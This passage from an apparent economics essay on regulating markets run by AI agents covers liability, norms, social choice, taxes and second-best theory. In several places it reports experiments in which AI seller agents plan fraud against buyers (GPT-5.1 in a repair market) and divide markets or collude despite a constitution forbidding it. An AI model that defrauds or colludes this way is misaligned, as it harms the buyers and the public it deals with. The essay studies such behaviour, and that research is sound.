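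When GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers, and sellers were told to maximize their own payoff, the sellers planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. No buyers took part in single-round markets. When a liability rule required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part. Sellers still overcharged where they could, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers. The experiment gave sellers no way to break the liability rule, but a real customer may be unable to prove that a mechanic did too little.

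Courts may also hesitate to blame an operator for what an agent did. Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely holds people liable for events that they could neither foresee nor control. One possible solution they describe is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for all its actions. The other is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Legal personhood could recreate the problem of firms too small to pay for the harm they cause, because an operator could give a dangerous agent very little money.

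Operators may not know what harm they do, and have little reason to find out. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest impact assessments like those that governments require before a motorway is built. They also expect social norms to help, since customers and employees can put pressure on a company, but caution that norms affect corporations only through the people in them.

### Norms for the AI itself

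Korinek and Balwit distinguish two ways for society to apply its norms to AI. It can impose them on operators, who pass them on to their systems, or it can impose them directly on the systems. Imposing them on operators is enough if operators fully comply and the systems do exactly what operators want. Korinek and Balwit argue that society should do both if either condition fails.

With perfectly faithful agents, the second condition always holds, so the case for direct norms depends entirely on operators who won't comply. A norm on the AI can make these operators easier to control, because an inspector can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than hundreds of loan officers. It can also prevent harm instead of punishing it, which matters when the operator could never pay for the damage. But the delivery company breaks no existing norm by waking the residents. Society would have to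 decide what the company owes the residents before writing that into any agent.

A sensible norm can go wrong if it applies to everybody, because output falls too far when buyers' and producers' agents both count the full harm. Output also falls too far if producers' agents count the harm and their operators pay the tax as well. Anyone writing such a norm has to specify whose agent counts the harm, and whether that agent should still count it where a tax applies.

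### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing between banning early lorries, charging them and leaving them alone. Ana prefers a ban to a charge and a charge to no rule. Ben prefers a charge to no rule and no rule to a ban. Carla prefers no rule to a ban and a ban to a charge. Two of the three therefore prefer a ban to a charge, two prefer a charge to no rule, and two prefer no rule to a ban. An agent that tried to follow the majority could never settle on an option, because a majority would always prefer another one.

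Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that changing the voting method can't solve the general problem. When people may rank three or more options in any order, no method except letting one person dictate the result can always produce a consistent social ranking and meet two modest conditions. A unanimous preference must prevail, and the social ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

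Korinek and Balwit reply that AI doesn't need a complete ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on which of B and C is better. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the resulting partial ordering, which leaves the choice open where people disagree. To cover more choices, they would accept nearly universal agreement instead of unanimity.

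Their reply works best for extreme harms, such as their example of human extinction, which almost everyone wants AI systems not to cause. It works less well for ordinary externalities, because most remedies leave somebody worse off. The tax of 20 costs buyers 350 and producers 350, reduces the harm to outsiders by 200 and raises 600 in revenue. Everybody can gain only if the buyers and producers receive all the revenue and the outsiders add at least another 100. A parliament could arrange those payments, but an agent deciding whether to sell the 35th unit can't. Without compensation, people will disagree about the sale.

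Relaxing unanimity can also bring the cycles back. In a cycle of 100 options, a person's ranking can agree with up to 99 of the 100 steps, so each step can have the support of a different 99 per cent of people.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from how much people care about outcomes, which Arrow's rankings leave out. They assume that a person's welfare depends on features of an outcome, such as noise and delay, and that a vector $\theta_n$ records how much person $n$ values each feature. If $\psi$ lists how much of each feature an AI's decisions produce on average, compared with choosing at random, that person's welfare is

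$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi.$$

Finding the AI that produces the highest total welfare then becomes a linear optimization problem, and designers can add limits on how much anyone may lose. Suppose using delivery schedule A instead of B raises two residents' welfare by 3 a day each and lowers a third's by 5. Using A every day gives the highest total. If nobody may lose more than 2 a day on average, the agent uses A on two days in five, and the total gain falls from 1 to 0.4 a day.

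The third resident could get more protection by claiming to lose 10. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting separately on each decision removes the incentive to exaggerate, because votes record only which option people prefer. But the residents would then choose A by two votes to one even if the third resident really would lose 10, for a net loss of 4. Somebody also has to choose how much weight each person gets. Companies commonly train models on pooled human ratings without deciding this, and the studies that Wojtowicz and colleagues cite find that this can give minorities too little weight.

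Leaving the choice to the model isn't a good solution either. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had language models share out work among smaller models of differing ability. Threats or temptations in the prompt made the allocations fairer but less efficient, while models limited to shorter answers favoured efficiency more. An operator could therefore change the welfare function by rewriting the prompt.

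### What prompts and training achieve

Telling an agent to behave well doesn't always work. In one version of the *Institutional AI* experiment, a written constitution in the prompt prohibited collusion and market division, but no one enforced it. Strong or severe market division occurred in 68.9 per cent of runs with the constitution, 71.1 per cent without it and 24.4 per cent with fines. Garra's warning about monitoring had a larger effect in a different pricing game, so the wording or the model may matter.

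Changing the agent's goal had a much larger effect in the repair market. When Erlei and Meub told sellers that their only objective was the total payoff of buyer and seller, fraud almost disappeared. The constitution may have had less effect because the agents under it still had profit as their goal. The two studies used different games and models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training can also make agents cooperate without giving up their own goals. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to maximize its own reward, made language models greedy. The study then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect what other agents learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated but punished greedy players.

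An operator might buy such an agent because it protects its own payoff. But residents can't punish a delivery company, so the agent would have no reason to avoid harming them. And rival sellers that cooperate and punish any seller that doesn't are a cartel. The smaller model trained in Agent Bazaar learned more directly from rewards for stable and honest markets, but an operator would still need a reason to choose it.

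### Who would buy an agent that reduces profit?

Suppose ten delivery firms each earn 20 a day. Quiet routes would cost each firm 30 more and save the residents 50. Unless its customers paid extra to benefit strangers, a firm whose agent chose the quiet routes would lose 10 a day, and owners who wanted profit would replace the agent.

The repair market shows the same pressure. Over 16 rounds, sellers told to maximize the total payoff produced a surplus of about 345 out of a possible 384, but they lost 60 while buyers gained 405. When buyers couldn't identify sellers from one round to the next, self-interested sellers produced a surplus of only 244 but earned 84 of it.

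Hadfield and Koh suggest that the market for agents could reward the wrong kind of cooperation. A supplier might attract customers by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high when they deal with one another.

A rule that binds every agent would remove the disadvantage of being considerate. If all ten firms had to use quiet routes, they could raise their prices by 30 without losing customers to one another. But the rule also has to let operators cover their costs. All four sellers in each of Erlei and Meub's markets had the same goal, and they still lost money when that goal was to increase the total payoff. Sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer produced about as much surplus and avoided ruinous prices, although most of the gain still went to buyers.

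Operators could also avoid the rule. Hadfield and Koh point out that users can download and modify some models, so a norm built into the original may not survive. They suggest that governments might license agents for particular kinds of work or restrict them to approved platforms. A firm would then have a commercial reason to keep its agent compliant. But whoever runs a platform may have their own reasons for keeping agents out, as Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows.

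For ordinary externalities, a tax on the operator seems better than a norm in the AI. The tax leaves the operator free to choose any agent and puts a price on the harm, which the agent can weigh against the benefits. The case for a norm in the AI is stronger when the harm could exceed what the operator could pay and nearly everyone agrees on preventing it.

### When fixing one failure makes another worse

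The tax worked because the market was otherwise competitive. In 1969 James Buchanan showed that taxing a polluting monopolist can reduce welfare. Suppose buyers would pay $100 - Q$ for the Qth unit, and each unit costs 20 to make and causes 40 of harm. The efficient output is 40, where the last unit is worth 60 to its buyer and costs society 60. A monopolist ignores the harm but restricts output to raise its price, and its most profitable output is also 40, so a tax on the harm would push output below the efficient level.

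| | No tax | Tax of 40 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 units, no loss | 20 units, loss of 200 |
| Competition | 80 units, loss of 800 | 40 units, no loss |

Introducing competition without a tax doubles output and loses 800, the entire net surplus. Taxing the monopolist without introducing competition loses 200. Doing both leaves output unchanged, but the 40 that buyers pay above cost then goes to the government instead of the monopolist. More generally, a firm with market power may produce either more or less pollution than is efficient (O'Reilly, *Market Structure and Externalities*).

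If each unit did only 20 of harm, the efficient output would be 60 units, but the monopolist would still produce 40. The government would have to pay it a subsidy of 40 per unit to get the efficient output. If each unit did 60 of harm, the right tax would be 40 per unit, less than the harm because the monopolist already restricts output.

This is an example of the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one condition for efficiency can't hold, meeting another may raise or lower welfare. Some earlier examples fit the theory too. When two football supporters failed to find each other, they missed a trade that would have harmed the neighbours more than it benefited the two of them, so agents that introduced them made the outcome worse. An agent that ends tacit collusion between polluting firms could also make the outcome worse, on a larger scale.

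Even under competition, the standard tax isn't always enough. *Limitation of Pigouvian Taxes* (1980) considers pollution that depends on both the number of steel plants and how much steel each one makes. A tax per tonne can't generally control both, so the government might also need to charge a fee for each plant.

Economists disagree about what officials should do when they know little about the other failures. Yew-Kwang Ng argues that officials should follow the ordinary rule, such as taxing the full harm, because they are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules*, answers that Ng's proof applies only to a market that already follows the rule, and few markets do. He argues that officials should leave things as they are if they can't tell which direction is better.

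But Lipsey agrees with Ng that governments should tax heavy polluters. He rejects the view that officials must do nothing until they have worked out the best policy for the whole economy. In the monopoly example, they would need only two figures from that market, how far the price exceeds the cost and how much harm each unit does. Both are 40, so the price already reflects the harm, and officials should not adopt either remedy without the other.

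### Matching remedies to failures

The table lists the remedy that seems best supported for each failure. Most of the support comes from theory and from experience with people, because the experiments with AI agents are small and artificial.

| Failure | Best-supported remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | A tax on the harm itself | Someone has to measure the harm, and agents will exploit whatever the tax misses |
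| Public good | Public funding from compulsory taxes | The government has to learn what people value, and taxes distort other choices |
| Collusion between sellers | Damages large enough to make high prices unprofitable | Tacit collusion is mostly legal and hard to prove |
| A single dominant seller | Easier entry for rivals and outside shopping agents | High fixed costs limit entry, and more competition can mean more pollution |
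| Hidden quality | Seller liability, backed by evidence that buyers can verify | Buyers may be unable to prove fraud, and dishonest sellers can change identity |
| Unravelling insurance | Compulsory cover at a shared premium, with transfers between insurers | Low-risk people pay more, and customers have less reason to prevent losses |
| Harm too large for the operator to pay for | Safety requirements that apply before the harm occurs | Regulators have to know which precautions work |
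| Consumer mistakes | Telling each buyer the relevant facts before the purchase | The seller often makes the forecast, and labels alone may change few choices |
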